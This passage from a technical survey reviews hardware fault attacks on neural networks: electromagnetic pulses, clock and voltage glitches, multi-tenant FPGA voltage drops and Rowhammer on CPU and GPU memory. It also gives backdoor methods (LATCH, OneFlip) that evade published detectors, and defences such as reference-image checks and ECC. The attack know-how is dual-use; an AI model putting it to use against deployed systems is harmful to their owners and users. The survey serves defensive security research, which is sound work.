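Between 18% and 31% of the pulses reduced accuracy from over 70% to below 5%, where it stayed until the researchers reloaded the model. This is much more useful to an attacker than a fault that lasts for one prediction, because one successful pulse affects every later prediction while the stick still reports normal operation. The "before" rows show that the pulse's position must be exact but its timing need not be. When the researchers aimed pulses at 2,750 random points before inference, only three made accuracy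 collapse.

The larger, 4-millimetre coil covered much of the chip. At higher pulse strengths it caused only device failures, probably because it disturbed the parts that control the device as well as those that store or process data. The 1-millimetre coil gave repeatable results. In two sessions of 64 pulses on different days, the counts for each outcome differed by at most one.

Kučerák and colleagues recorded the network's raw outputs for 22 of the collapses. In 12 of them, outputs had reached the limits of the number range and the network gave every picture the same label. That label varied between collapses even though the pulse settings were identical, so the attacker could not choose it. In the other 10, the outputs looked normal in size, but only about 23% of the answers matched those of the intact network. The researchers could not tell whether the pulses had damaged weights, instructions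 or configuration data, since any of these would stay wrong until the next reload.

VGG-11 had many more small losses of accuracy than the two ResNets. Kučerák and colleagues suspect that its large fully connected layers absorb some errors, but their timing was accurate only to milliseconds, too coarse to link a fault to a layer. They also had only one stick, so it is not known whether another would have the same sensitive spots. An attacker who had to search for them on the victim's own device would crash it many times.

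The researchers recommend that the host computer regularly classify a few reference pictures and reload the model if an answer changes. One picture is not enough, because in the milder kind of collapse it would still receive its usual label about 23% of the time. If errors on different pictures were independent, fewer than one such collapse in a thousand would pass a check with five pictures. Maji, Lee and colleagues instead built detection into the chip. Their accelerator uses lightweight cryptography to detect fault attacks, including pulses that corrupt the weights or inputs as the chip reads them.

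### Weights in non-volatile memory and stolen parameters

Reloading the model repaired the Intel stick because the host computer had an intact copy. It might not help a device whose only copy is in the memory under attack. Goswami, Chetry and colleagues (2025) aimed pulses at a neural network on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The weights were in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. According to the summary by Hommes and colleagues, the corrupted weights reduced accuracy by up to 40% when the pulses hit sensitive layers. If a pulse changes the stored value, and not just one reading of it, restarting the device will load the same wrong weight.

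Manufacturers are interested in newer kinds of non-volatile memory because they save energy in small devices. One is ferroelectric RAM, which stores each bit in the electrical polarisation of a crystal. A doctoral thesis, *Investigation of Security Vulnerabilities in Emerging Compute Architectures*, tests commercial ferroelectric memories, and accelerators for very small networks, against electromagnetic faults and eavesdropping.

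Pulses can also help an attacker steal a model. *SNIFF* had calculated weights from the effect of a flipped sign bit, but only in simulation, and an attacker can hardly rely on a coil to flip exactly that bit. Mun, Huh and Han (2025), in *Fault Injection Attack Against Deep Neural Network*, assume instead that the fault flips random bits. Theft with a coil is more plausible when the attacker doesn't need to flip a chosen bit. Hommes and colleagues report that this attack used pulses on an 8-bit microcontroller during the softmax calculation and revealed weights and biases of the output layer. But the output layer is usually a small part of a network, so the thief would need another way to obtain the rest, unless the owner had retrained only the last layer of a public model.

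### LATCH: a backdoor triggered by a pulse

None of these pulses let the attacker freely choose the wrong answer. Hommes and colleagues gave the attacker this choice in 2026 with an attack they call LATCH. They first measured which wrong value a pulse reliably produces on a given chip, then planted a backdoor in the network that responds to that value.

The target was again a Cortex-M4 running 8-bit convolutional networks, this time with the CMSIS-NN routines. Pulses during one multiply-and-add instruction in the second convolutional layer repeatedly changed a single byte of the layer's output to 127, the largest INT8 value. One such error among thousands of activations did not affect the accuracy of an ordinary network.

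The researchers planted the backdoor in two ways. In the first, they wrote the value 127 into that position for 10% of the training examples and labelled those examples as class 7, so the network learned to associate the value with the class. In the second, which needs no training data, they edited the weights after training so that a large value at that position travels through the remaining layers and raises the score of class 7, while the usual value of zero adds nothing. On MNIST, the edited network was 97.4% accurate on normal inputs, compared with 99.4% for the network trained with the backdoor.

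Once the pulse had produced the right value, the network answered "class 7" in every test. Producing that value was the difficult part:

| Images | Where the pulse struck | Pulses that caused the intended fault |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | copying of the input picture | 34.3% |
| MNIST | first convolutional layer | 20.2% |
| MNIST | second convolutional layer | 17.8% |
| MNIST | one instruction in the second layer | 13.0% |
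| CIFAR10 | second convolutional layer | 5.8% |

At a 13% success rate, the first success came after a median of six attempts. At 5.8%, an attacker would need about 17 attempts on average. Hommes and colleagues argue that the attacker can keep trying. This is reasonable if a camera classifies the same scene many times a second, but less so if the device makes one decision and some failed pulses restart it. The low rates come from the coil, not the backdoor, since voltage glitches caused the intended fault in the convolutional layers in at least 99.9% of attempts.

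The main advantage of LATCH over an ordinary backdoor is that it is harder to detect. Hommes and colleagues tested four published detectors against both. On CIFAR10, three of the four found a backdoor that responds to a changed pixel, but none found the LATCH backdoor in the second convolutional layer. When they adapted one detector by injecting the fault during its tests, it found the LATCH backdoor almost every time but also rejected nearly all legitimate inputs.

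A software defence worked better. Hommes and colleagues rewrote the routine that copies the input so that it loads each byte twice, adds and subtracts a different random number each time, and compares the results. In 500 attempts, no pulse triggered the backdoor, and the check raised an alarm 21.4% of the time. Two well-timed faults could still defeat the check, but the researchers' pulse generator could not recover quickly enough to produce them. Protecting the multiply-and-add instruction in the same way turns one instruction into ten, which would make the whole network much slower.

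LATCH requires both a compromised supply chain and physical access to the device, but an attacker who has either one can often attack the network without the other. Someone who can alter the model before delivery could plant an ordinary backdoor and trigger it with a sticker on a road sign, with no equipment near the chip. An attacker with physical access can cause wrong answers in an unmodified network using a coil held over the chip. Combining the two makes sense only for an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer and expects the buyer to test the model for backdoors.

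Hommes and colleagues reply that embedded devices are often physically accessible and that many developers download models from public collections. Each requirement is plausible on its own, but the attacker also has to know which chip and software will run the model, because the value that a pulse produces depends on both, and has to practise on a copy of the board. In the experiments, the program signalled when to fire the pulse. Hommes and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right moment without this signal would be harder, and leave that problem to future work.

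## Clock and voltage glitches

A glitch on the clock or supply line reaches the whole chip, unlike an electromagnetic pulse, which disturbs the part under the coil. Glitching also needs the least equipment of any method that requires physical contact. In *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a ChipWhisperer, a small off-the-shelf tool for such experiments. Gaine and colleagues, by contrast, needed benches costing tens of thousands of euros for their electromagnetic pulse and laser experiments.

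### A result stored too early

A digital chip works in steps set by its clock. During each clock cycle, signals leave one group of registers (small storage cells), pass through logic circuits and arrive at the next group, which stores whatever value is there at the next tick. The stored value is reliable only if

T ≥ t_out + t_logic + t_setup

where T is the length of the cycle, t_out the time a register takes to put out its value, t_logic the delay through the logic, and t_setup the short time for which the result must be stable before the tick.

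Suppose the clock cycle lasts 10 nanoseconds, the slowest path needs 9 in total and a faster one needs 5. A clock glitch that shortens one cycle to 6 nanoseconds doesn't leave the slow path enough time to finish. A dip in the supply voltage has the same effect without changing the clock, because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If both paths take 20% longer, the slow one needs 10.8 nanoseconds and finishes too late, while the fast one needs 6 and still finishes in time.

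An unfinished result can be badly wrong. When a simple adder computes 127 + 1, a carry has to travel through all the bits to turn 01111111 into 10000000. If the clock ticks when the carry has reached only the lowest four bits, the register stores 01110000, which is 112 instead of 128. In a processor, the late signal may belong to an instruction, and the processor often skips that instruction.

The attacker chooses when the glitch occurs, but the chip's layout determines which paths fail. A laser is far more selective about location, so Lee and colleagues' description of glitches as highly accurate and lasers as relatively inaccurate is fair only for timing. A clock glitch also requires control of the clock signal, which is difficult if the chip generates its clock internally. A voltage glitch requires access to the supply line, and the unstable supply may stop the device.

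### How one skipped branch makes every image class 0

A glitch does not have to be selective if it hits a step where almost any interruption is harmful. Fukuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2022), in *Fault Injection Attacks Utilizing Waveform Pattern Matching against Neural Networks*, found such a step in softmax, where *DeepLaser* had failed to cause any misclassification with a laser. They used a clock glitch on an 8-bit microcontroller, which Hommes and colleagues identify as an ATxmega128.

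Softmax divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The program does this in three stages:

1. It sets every output, and a running total, to 0.
2. It takes the classes one at a time, starting with class 0. For each, it computes the exponential of the score, stores it as the output and adds it to the total.
3. It divides every output by the total.

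A branch instruction at the end of the second stage sends the processor back for the next class. If a glitch makes the processor skip this branch after class 0, the program goes straight to the division. The table shows the effect on a network with three classes, where the correct answer is class 2.

| Class | Score | Exponential | Normal probability | Output before division, with fault | Final output, with fault |
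|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 | 2.72 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

The total contains only class 0's exponential, so class 0 gets a probability of 2.72/2.72 = 1 whatever its score. The other outputs are still 0 from the first stage. If the loop ends one pass later, the outputs are 0.27, 0.73 and 0, and the program predicts class 1. The attacker can therefore exclude every class after a certain point in the list, but can't choose freely among the rest.

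Lee and colleagues report that this attack reduced accuracy to 11.2%. An earlier preprint from the same university, *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), gives a misclassification rate of 98.6%. The two figures agree if the rate excludes images that belong to class 0. With ten equally common classes, those images would contribute 10 percentage points of accuracy, and the 1.4% of other images still classified correctly would add about 1.3.

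Fukuda and colleagues also timed the glitch without a signal from the target program. They recorded the chip's power consumption in advance and picked out a distinctive stretch of the waveform. Their equipment continuously compared this stretch with the live signal and triggered the glitch when the difference became small enough. This is more realistic than the laser and electromagnetic experiments in which the target program signalled when to inject the fault, although the attacker still has to record and study the waveform first. As a defence, Fukuda and colleagues proposed starting the running total from a random number, which changes the waveform and prevents the match.

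### The same attack on a Cortex-M4

Lee and colleagues repeated the attack on an STM32F303, a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, and also timed the glitch from the power waveform. They extended it to two-class networks, which have a single sigmoid output, and the glitch caused the same sigmoid fault as in *DeepLaser*. This fault turns a confident "dog" prediction into a confident "cat" prediction.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
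|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | fully connected | 95.88% | 16.09% |
| CIFAR10 | InceptionNet | 91.66% | 10.61% |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet | 88.38% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR10 | VGGNet | 93.30% | 10.00% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | fully connected | 100% | 1.20% |
| Dogs or cats | InceptionNet | 96.25% | 1.10% |
| Dogs or cats | ResNet | 91.00% | 4.40% |
| Dogs or cats | VGGNet | 90.45% | 1.75% |

With ten classes, the remaining accuracy comes mostly from images that belong to class 0. With two classes, accuracy falls far below the 50% expected by chance, because the fault reverses nearly every answer. At one point the paper gives 1,069 correct answers among the 10,000 MNIST images, which does not match 16.09% and is probably a misprint for 1,609.

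The tests on larger networks add less evidence than one might expect from their names. Ordinary VGG networks have millions of weights, too many for a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of flash, and Lee and colleagues do not give the size of theirs. The attack also begins only after the network has computed its final scores, so the earlier layers make little difference. Quantising the weights would not prevent the attack, since the fault does not change them. But a program that needs only the label can leave out softmax and pick the highest score directly, so it has no summation loop to interrupt.

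The 2024 preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, compared clock and voltage glitches on the same type of chip. Clock glitches reduced a fully connected network's accuracy from 97.74% to 9.77%. Voltage glitches reduced it to 12.51% and made the chip stop responding much more often. Clock glitches aimed at the fourth pass of the loop made the network misclassify every image of a digit of 4 or higher, while voltage glitches had a success rate of 81.52%. Clock glitches may not outperform voltage glitches on other targets, since the voltage glitches that Hommes and colleagues used for LATCH rarely missed.

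Lee and colleagues propose a defence that checks whether the loop has handled every class and whether the probabilities add up to 1. The faulty outputs in the three-class example also add up to 1, so the program has to compute the exponentials again before dividing. The check then adds 2.72/2.72, 7.39/2.72 and 54.60/2.72, gets about 23.8 and stops the program. In 10,000 attempts on the MNIST network, the defence detected 9,256 faults. In another 719 attempts, the glitch failed and the answer was correct. The remaining 25 answers were wrong, about as many as the undisturbed network's own errors would produce. Softmax took 89% longer, but it is a tiny part of the network's calculation.

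### Glitches inside FPGA accelerators

On a microcontroller, a glitch usually disturbs one instruction at a time. An FPGA accelerator performs thousands of multiplications and additions in parallel, so one glitched clock cycle can corrupt many of them. Designers often run the multiply-and-add blocks at twice the speed of the surrounding logic, which leaves these blocks very little spare time in each cycle.

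Liu, Chang and colleagues attacked these blocks in *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection* (2020). They disturbed the convolutional layers of nine ImageNet networks running on a Xilinx FPGA. Without any knowledge of the networks, they had to glitch 10% of the clock cycles used for computation to make eight of the nine misclassify over 98% of images. When they knew the model and the inputs, they could make ResNet50 misclassify every test image by glitching at most 1.7% of the cycles. The faults changed only intermediate results, not the stored weights.

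Ordoñez and Yang, in *Derailed* (2024), gained more control by attacking the last fully connected layer. The accelerator computes the scores for ImageNet's thousand classes in order, up to 16 at a time, so the timing of the glitch determines which classes it affects. A glitch halfway through the layer affects classes near the middle of the list. Some of their scores rise and others fall, and one large rise is enough to give a wrong class the highest score.

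They first glitched different moments across the whole prediction for 300 images and found that glitches near the end reduced accuracy most. They then varied the timing more finely on about 30,000 images. The glitch moved 93% of images into the chosen group of about 16 neighbouring classes on ResNet50, 92% on MobileNetV2 and 81% on InceptionV1, all with 8-bit weights. The attacker does not choose an exact label, although the paper's subtitle describes arbitrary control of the outputs.

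In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) attacked argmax, the step that finds the highest score. The circuit compares the scores one at a time and stores the class with the highest so far. With the scores 1, 2 and 4 from the earlier example, it stores class 0, then class 1, then class 2. If a glitch disrupts the last comparison, class 1 remains the result. A single glitch made the circuit skip the chosen class in 80% to 87% of cases, and the attack did not affect images of other classes.

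Malik and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. The two lower figures probably describe only images of the attacked class, because they equal 94.7 minus 87 and 94.7 minus 80, and accuracy over all ten MNIST digits could not fall that far if only one digit was affected. Malik and colleagues also call theirs the first successful targeted attack on a convolutional network on an FPGA, although Ordoñez and Yang had steered predictions a year earlier. Hommes and colleagues point out that "targeted" here means choosing which class to suppress, not which wrong label replaces it.

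| Step disturbed | Board or chip | Number format | What the attacker had to know about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-and-add in convolutional layers | ZCU102 | not given in the abstract | nothing, or the model and inputs for fewer glitches |
| Last fully connected layer | KV260 | 8-bit | nothing in advance, but could see the outputs |
| Argmax | Artix-7 | not given in the abstract | when the circuit compares the chosen class |

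An attacker who needs no knowledge of the network may still need to know about the device. Hommes and colleagues object that all three attacks assume access to the hardware design and precise control of the internal clock. Ordoñez and Yang, for example, built the glitch circuit into the same FPGA as the accelerator, which signaled the circuit at the start of each prediction. They suggest that an outsider could detect this moment from the power consumption, but did not test the idea. An attacker who can rewire a device's clock could probably also replace its network, so these results are more useful for finding vulnerable steps than for judging the risk to a finished product.

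### A neighbour on the same chip

In a data centre, the attacker might not need to touch the board. An FPGA can be large enough for two customers, or tenants, to run separate circuits on it at the same time. Both circuits draw power from the same supply network, even if they are not otherwise connected.

The malicious tenant loads a circuit made of many small cells that switch rapidly, and turns them all on at once. The voltage regulator cannot respond immediately, and the capacitors that cover short peaks in demand hold only a limited charge, so the voltage drops throughout the chip for some nanoseconds. This affects the neighbour's circuit just as a voltage glitch applied by hand would. The tenant can also use the shared supply to spy on the neighbour. Different layers of a network draw different amounts of power, so a circuit that measures small changes in its own speed can detect which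 layer is running.

Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021), in *DeepStrike*, tested this on a PYNQ-Z1 development board with an 8-bit LeNet-5 that was 96.17% accurate on MNIST. Their attacker knew neither the network's details nor its inputs and outputs. The attack lowered accuracy by at most 14%, using 4,500 voltage drops during the second convolutional layer. The same number of drops at random moments lowered accuracy less. In separate tests, the multiply-and-add blocks sometimes repeated their previous result and sometimes produced a value with no clear pattern. Luo and colleagues think a long sum can absorb many of the repeated results, which would explain why the first fully connected layer was less vulnerable than the convolution. Ordoñez and Yang found the opposite, but they attacked the last layer, where no later layer can absorb the error.

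*Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) did far more damage by attacking the weights as they were loaded into the chip. Large networks do not fit in an FPGA's own memory, so the accelerator loads their weights from outside in small packages, one per clock cycle. A voltage drop can delay a package so that the receiver stores it twice and loses the next one. If the packages contain 12, −7 and 30, the accelerator might receive 12, 12 and 30.

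The attacker can use an evolutionary search to choose which package to hit. The search tries various positions, keeps the most damaging ones and varies them further. It needs only sample images, the network's outputs and the time when the weights are loading, not the values of the weights. On a ZCU104 board running an 8-bit ResNet-50, attacking 26 packages made the network misclassify every picture of an ostrich and lowered its overall accuracy from 72.97% to 46.96%. On YOLOv2, a network with 16-bit weights that locates objects in pictures, 30 attacks lowered a standard precision score from 0.428 to 0.06.

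The most dramatic result is for MobileNetV2, whose accuracy fell from 70.79% to 0.19% after one duplicated package. But that attacker knew the whole model and searched in a software copy, and Rakin, Luo and colleagues state that all results were measured on the board only for the attacks without model knowledge. Finding 26 packages in those attacks takes at least 25 minutes, with 100 rounds of search per package and 0.588 seconds per prediction. The accelerator also reloads the weights for each image, so the attacker has to repeat the faults to keep causing wrong predictions.

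Design checks offer some protection because FPGA tools can detect the simplest power-wasting circuits. In *Deep-Dup*, a circuit that passes these checks caused the intended fault in 58.91% of attempts, compared with 84.84% for the simpler circuit. Loading the weights in a new random order each time also hindered an attacker with no knowledge of the model. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 protected this way still had 53.3% accuracy after 180 attacks, whereas 28 attacks had reduced the unprotected network to chance. By one estimate, however, such shuffling can raise energy use to as much as nine times the normal level.

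In both experiments, the researchers divided a development board between a victim and an attacker; neither used a cloud provider's live service. Rakin, Luo and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that cloud providers did not yet let several customers use one FPGA simultaneously, and Luo and colleagues left commercial clouds to future work. The ZCU104 has the same kind of FPGA structure as Amazon's rented machines, so the electrical effect is plausible there, but a customer who has the whole chip shares it with no one they could attack.

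Software can also lower the voltage of graphics processors, because their drivers can adjust voltage and frequency to save power. In *Lightning* (2021), Sun, Qiu and colleagues used this feature to cause errors on three commercial graphics processors. Faults at arbitrary moments had little effect on accuracy, but faults aimed at sensitive parts of the calculation lowered it by 64.5% on average and by up to 78.3%. According to Ordoñez and Yang, finding those parts required complete knowledge of the model. The attacker also needs permission to change the voltage, which a cloud provider can withhold from its customers.

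## Rowhammer on processor and graphics memory

Rowhammer requires only a program running on the same machine as the network, with no equipment at the device. In 2020 researchers used it to ruin the accuracy of networks with 8-bit weights stored in main memory, and in 2025 another team did the same to networks with 16-bit weights in a graphics card's memory.

### Why a neighbouring row loses its charge

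DRAM stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form grids called banks. To read a value, the memory activates the whole row that contains it by switching the voltage on a wire along the row and copying the row's contents into a buffer. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row by reading it and writing it back, usually at least once every 32 or 64 milliseconds.

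Each activation also disturbs the rows next to it. Yao and colleagues explain that switching one row's wire strengthens the electrical coupling between cells, and the neighbouring capacitors leak faster. A single activation does no harm, but thousands of them between two refreshes can drain a weak cell so far that the memory reads the wrong value. The next refresh writes that value back.

The number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites about 139,000 for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for the newer DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. DDR4 chips have a defence called Target Row Refresh, which tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also access decoy rows to use up that capacity.

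Most cells never flip, and the same few weak cells flip each time. A given cell flips only from 1 to 0 or only from 0 to 1, because leakage can only empty a capacitor, and some cells represent a 1 by a full capacitor while others represent it by an empty one. Yao and colleagues found that restarting the computer could reverse the direction but did not change which cells were weak.

### A damaging bit has to lie on a weak cell

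In the 4-gigabyte memory module that Yao and colleagues attacked, about 600,000 bits could flip, or one in 57,000. The Bit-Flip Attack chooses bits by how much flipping them would damage the network, so a chosen bit will almost certainly lie on a cell that cannot flip. The attacker therefore has to make sure the chosen bits lie on cells that can.

The operating system allocates memory in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. It can put a page of weights in any free physical page, but the order of the bits within the page stays the same. If the bit the attacker wants to flip is the 5,000th in its page, the attacker needs a physical page whose 5,000th cell is weak and flips in the right direction. With 600,000 weak cells spread evenly over 32,768 positions, about 18 physical pages would have a weak cell at any given position, and about nine of those cells would flip in the right direction.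 On a module with a thousandth as many weak cells, most positions would have none.

Attackers find the weak cells by testing memory allocated to their own program. They then release a suitable page when the system is likely to reuse it for the victim's weights.

### *DeepHammer*: the Bit-Flip Attack on real memory

*DeepHammer* was the first attack to flip chosen bits of a quantised network in real memory while the network was in use. Yao and colleagues ran it against a prediction service with 8-bit weights, on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3 memory. The attacker's program had no special privileges, but it could read the file that contained the weights.

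Their search ranks bits by gradient, as the original Bit-Flip Attack does, and then checks each candidate against the list of weak cells. It discards a bit if no physical page has a weak cell at the same position that flips in the right direction, and it favours bits with many possible locations. The table gives results for six of the 12 combinations of network and dataset.

| Data | Network | Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Chance | Flips |
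|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 0.65 million | 90.20% | 10.00% | 10% | 3 |
| Spoken commands | VGG-11 | 132 million | 96.36% | 3.43% | 8.33% | 5 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 90.70% | 10.92% | 10% | 21 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG-16 | 138 million | 93.24% | 10.82% | 10% | 13 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 2.1 million | 72.01% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 2 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 11 million | 69.52% | 0.19% | 0.1% | 24 |

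Between 2 and 24 bit flips were enough in all 12 combinations. The accuracies in the table are predictions from the search, which assume that every chosen bit flips. The researchers then carried out the attacks on the real machine. For VGG-16, they tried three sets of 13, 18 and 20 bits. Hammering took between 66 and 96 seconds, and accuracy fell to between 10.70% and 10.88%. Every attack finished within ten minutes, including the time to recheck the weak cells where a restart had reversed them. Finding those cells took about five hours per bank, but the attacker can do that in advance.

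The damaged networks gave almost every input the same label. This may explain why accuracy on spoken commands fell below chance, since accuracy would then equal that label's share of the test recordings. The attacker can also choose the label by running the search on examples from one class. In one case, 18 bit flips made a ResNet-20 put 99.63% of test images into the chosen class.

It is hard to say how many more flips the attacker needs because of the restriction to weak cells. ResNet-18 needed 24 flips here and 13 in the unrestricted simulation by Rakin and colleagues, but the two networks were prepared separately, and such counts vary from one trained network to another. Yao and colleagues needed 21 flips with the restriction and 20 without it on their own ResNet-20.

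The restriction matters more in memory with fewer weak cells. To imitate such modules, the researchers repeated the search with random samples of the weak cells. With only one in a thousand of these cells left, the attack still succeeded on AlexNet and VGG-11 but failed on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. ResNet-20 was already harder to attack with one in a hundred left, when its accuracy fell no lower than 15.75%.

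Small networks are difficult Rowhammer targets because they occupy few memory pages, which gives an attacker fewer bits to choose from. The 270,000 weights of ResNet-20 fill about 66 pages, so 600 weak cells could line up with at most about 40,000 of its bits. AlexNet has 61 million weights, and the same 600 cells could line up with almost nine million of its bits. Larger networks may, however, tolerate more random damage.

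Yao and colleagues also found that unplanned flips could partly undo the damage, so the attack has to avoid flipping other weak cells in the same row. They did this by controlling the data in the neighbouring rows, because a cell is more likely to flip next to some values than others.

### Reading weights and planting a backdoor

An attacker can also use this dependence on neighbouring values to read memory. If a weak cell in the attacker's own memory flips more readily next to one value than the other, the attacker can hammer it and infer a bit in the victim's row from whether it flips. Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues used this method in *DeepSteal* (2022) to recover some, but not all, of the bits in a network's weights. They then trained a substitute network that agrees with the recovered bits, much as Hector and colleagues did with bits recovered by laser. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues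 measured the same dependence on a graphics card and suggested that it could leak data there too.

OneFlip, which Li, Meng and colleagues proposed in 2025, plants a backdoor in a network with floating-point weights by flipping one bit. Flipping the highest exponent bit would wreck the network, so the attacker flips a lower exponent bit to make one weight in the last layer only moderately larger. For example, an FP32 weight of 0.75 has the exponent 126, stored as 01111110. Flipping the last of these bits gives 127 and changes the weight to 1.5. The attacker then designs a pattern that, when added to an image, strongly activates the neuron that feeds this weight, and the larger weight raises the target class's score. Ordinary images activate the neuron much less, so the network still classifies most of them correctly. The method depends on exponent bits, which integer weights do not have.

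### Eight flips in graphics memory

Graphics cards seemed harder to attack than ordinary computers. According to Lin and colleagues, reading graphics memory takes about four times as long as reading a processor's memory, graphics memory refreshes its rows more often, and NVIDIA does not disclose how addresses map to rows. The team made up for the slow reads by issuing many in parallel, and worked out the row layout from differences in access time.

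Rowhammer flipped eight bits, each in a different row, across four banks of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. That is about one bit in 540 million. No flips were found on an A100, a server card that uses HBM, a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

Eight weak cells were still enough to attack FP16 networks. The victim's program ran image classifiers trained on ImageNet and alternated with the attacker's program on the same card. Lin and colleagues tested four of the cells, all of which flipped from 0 to 1. For each cell, they placed the model at 50 random locations in memory, so that a different weight lay on the cell each time, and reported the largest drop in accuracy. The table shows the results for ResNet50, which was 80.26% accurate before the attack.

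| Weak cell | Bit of the FP16 weight | Lowest accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | highest exponent bit | 0.08% |
| D3 | highest exponent bit | 0.02% |
| B1 | lowest fraction bit | 80.24% |
| B2 | fraction bit worth 1/16 | 80.24% |

With D1 or D3, the accuracy of four other networks fell to between 0.04% and 0.12%, also about chance. These are the worst results from 50 placements, and a typical placement did much less damage. After two placements at D1, the networks had lost 20% of their accuracy on average, and after eight, more than 99%. Outside a laboratory, the attacker would probably have to wait for the victim to reload the model before each new attempt.

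The result depends on the FP16 format in two ways. First, as in FP32, the highest exponent bit is 0 in nearly every trained weight, and setting it makes the weight enormous. Second, an FP16 weight takes up two bytes and its highest exponent bit is in the second, so every second byte in memory contains such a bit. D1 and D3 happen to be at that position. Moving the model changes which weight lies on the cell, but the software shifts the model in steps of 256 bytes, so the cell always affects the same bit of the weight.

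An FP32 weight takes up four bytes, and its highest exponent bit is in the fourth. None of the eight cells was at that position. D1 and D3 must therefore have fallen in the second byte, which is part of the fraction, where a flip changes the weight by at most 0.2%. This is why Lin and colleagues could not seriously damage FP32 networks. They had scanned only four of the card's few hundred banks, and they expect a longer search would find a suitable cell.

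Eight fixed cells would be much less useful against 8-bit weights. In tests by Yao and colleagues, a single bit flip in a quantised network caused no visible loss of accuracy 99% of the time. The damaging combinations in *DeepHammer* were chosen from hundreds of thousands of weak cells.

### Three attacks on page tables in April 2026

Three groups disclosed stronger attacks on NVIDIA cards in early April 2026, the last on 3 April, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. All three target the card's page tables, which record what part of memory each program may use. A bit flip can make one entry point to another page table. The attacker's program can then rewrite its own permissions and read or change anything on the card.

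Two of the three target the computer as a whole rather than a neural network. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and found that nearly all the RTX A6000s were vulnerable, with an average of 129 flips per bank on their main test card. They gained control of the host computer's memory from the card in 63 seconds on average over 100 trials. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues found more than 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and also reached the host's memory. Both attacks on the host work only when the computer's IOMMU is switched off. This unit limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a graphics card can reach.

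The third attack does concern neural networks. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used their access to an RTX A6000 to replace one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, with an instruction that does nothing. The accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers that use the library then fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the level of chance. The change would be hard to notice from running speed, since AlexNet ran about 1% slower and the other four networks ran between 3% and 7% faster.

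The library's code contained 5,436 branches. The researchers made 1,000 attempts with randomly chosen branches and found none that ruined every network. They then disabled large blocks of code to see which ones mattered and narrowed the search step by step. This took less than two hours and needed only AlexNet, which they could test on their own machine.

Chen and colleagues had already shown that damaged code can ruin a network whose weights are intact. In their attack, Rowhammer had to flip a bit of the code itself, but in *GPUBreach* it only has to flip a bit in a page table, which lets the attacker change the code with ordinary memory writes. The same access would let an attacker overwrite any number of weights, so neither the small number of flips nor the number format would limit the damage. Lin and colleagues also copied a language model's weights from the memory of a running server,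 whereas DeepSteal had to reconstruct a network from scattered bits.

*GPUBreach* went on to take over the host computer, even with the IOMMU switched on, by exploiting errors in NVIDIA's driver. Like the other two papers, it assumed that the card's error correction was off.

### What error-correcting memory stops

Error-correcting memory (ECC), which NVIDIA recommends as the main defence against these attacks, stores extra check bits with the data. A simple but very inefficient code illustrates its strengths and limits by storing each bit four times, so that the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111.

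- One flip turns 0000 into 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the memory restores it.
- Two flips give 0011, which is equally close to both valid patterns. The memory can report an error but cannot repair it.
- Three flips give 0111. The nearest valid pattern is now 1111, so the memory "repairs" the remaining 0 and returns the wrong value as if it were correct.

Real codes use far fewer check bits but have similar limits. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer from their tests in *GPUThor* that the A6000 protects each 16 bytes of data with one extra byte.

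A code of this kind stops attacks that flip isolated bits. The eight flips in *GPUHammer* were all in different rows, so ECC would have corrected each one. It would also have corrected the flips in *DeepHammer*, which the search spreads over different pages. On the A6000, ECC uses about 6% of the memory, reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. This overhead is modest, but it explains why many owners leave ECC off. *GPUBreach* identifies two cloud providers whose A4000 and A6000 cards had ECC switched off by default.

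Hu and colleagues called ECC a stopgap and pointed to earlier attacks that had defeated it in processor memory. Nobody had produced enough flips on a graphics card to test whether ECC could be defeated there too, until *GPUThor* did in September 2026. Earlier attacks had accessed the decoy rows as often as the rows next to the victim, which wasted much of the available time. Lin and colleagues directed most accesses to the rows next to the victim and obtained between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card, compared with 16 per gigabyte in *GPUHammer*.

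Without ECC, the four cards had so many flips that two fell within the same 16 bytes in 387 places, and three did in two places. The researchers then switched ECC on for their own A6000, but could not do so for the other three cards because they were rented. In four banks, they recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that it corrected wrongly without a warning.

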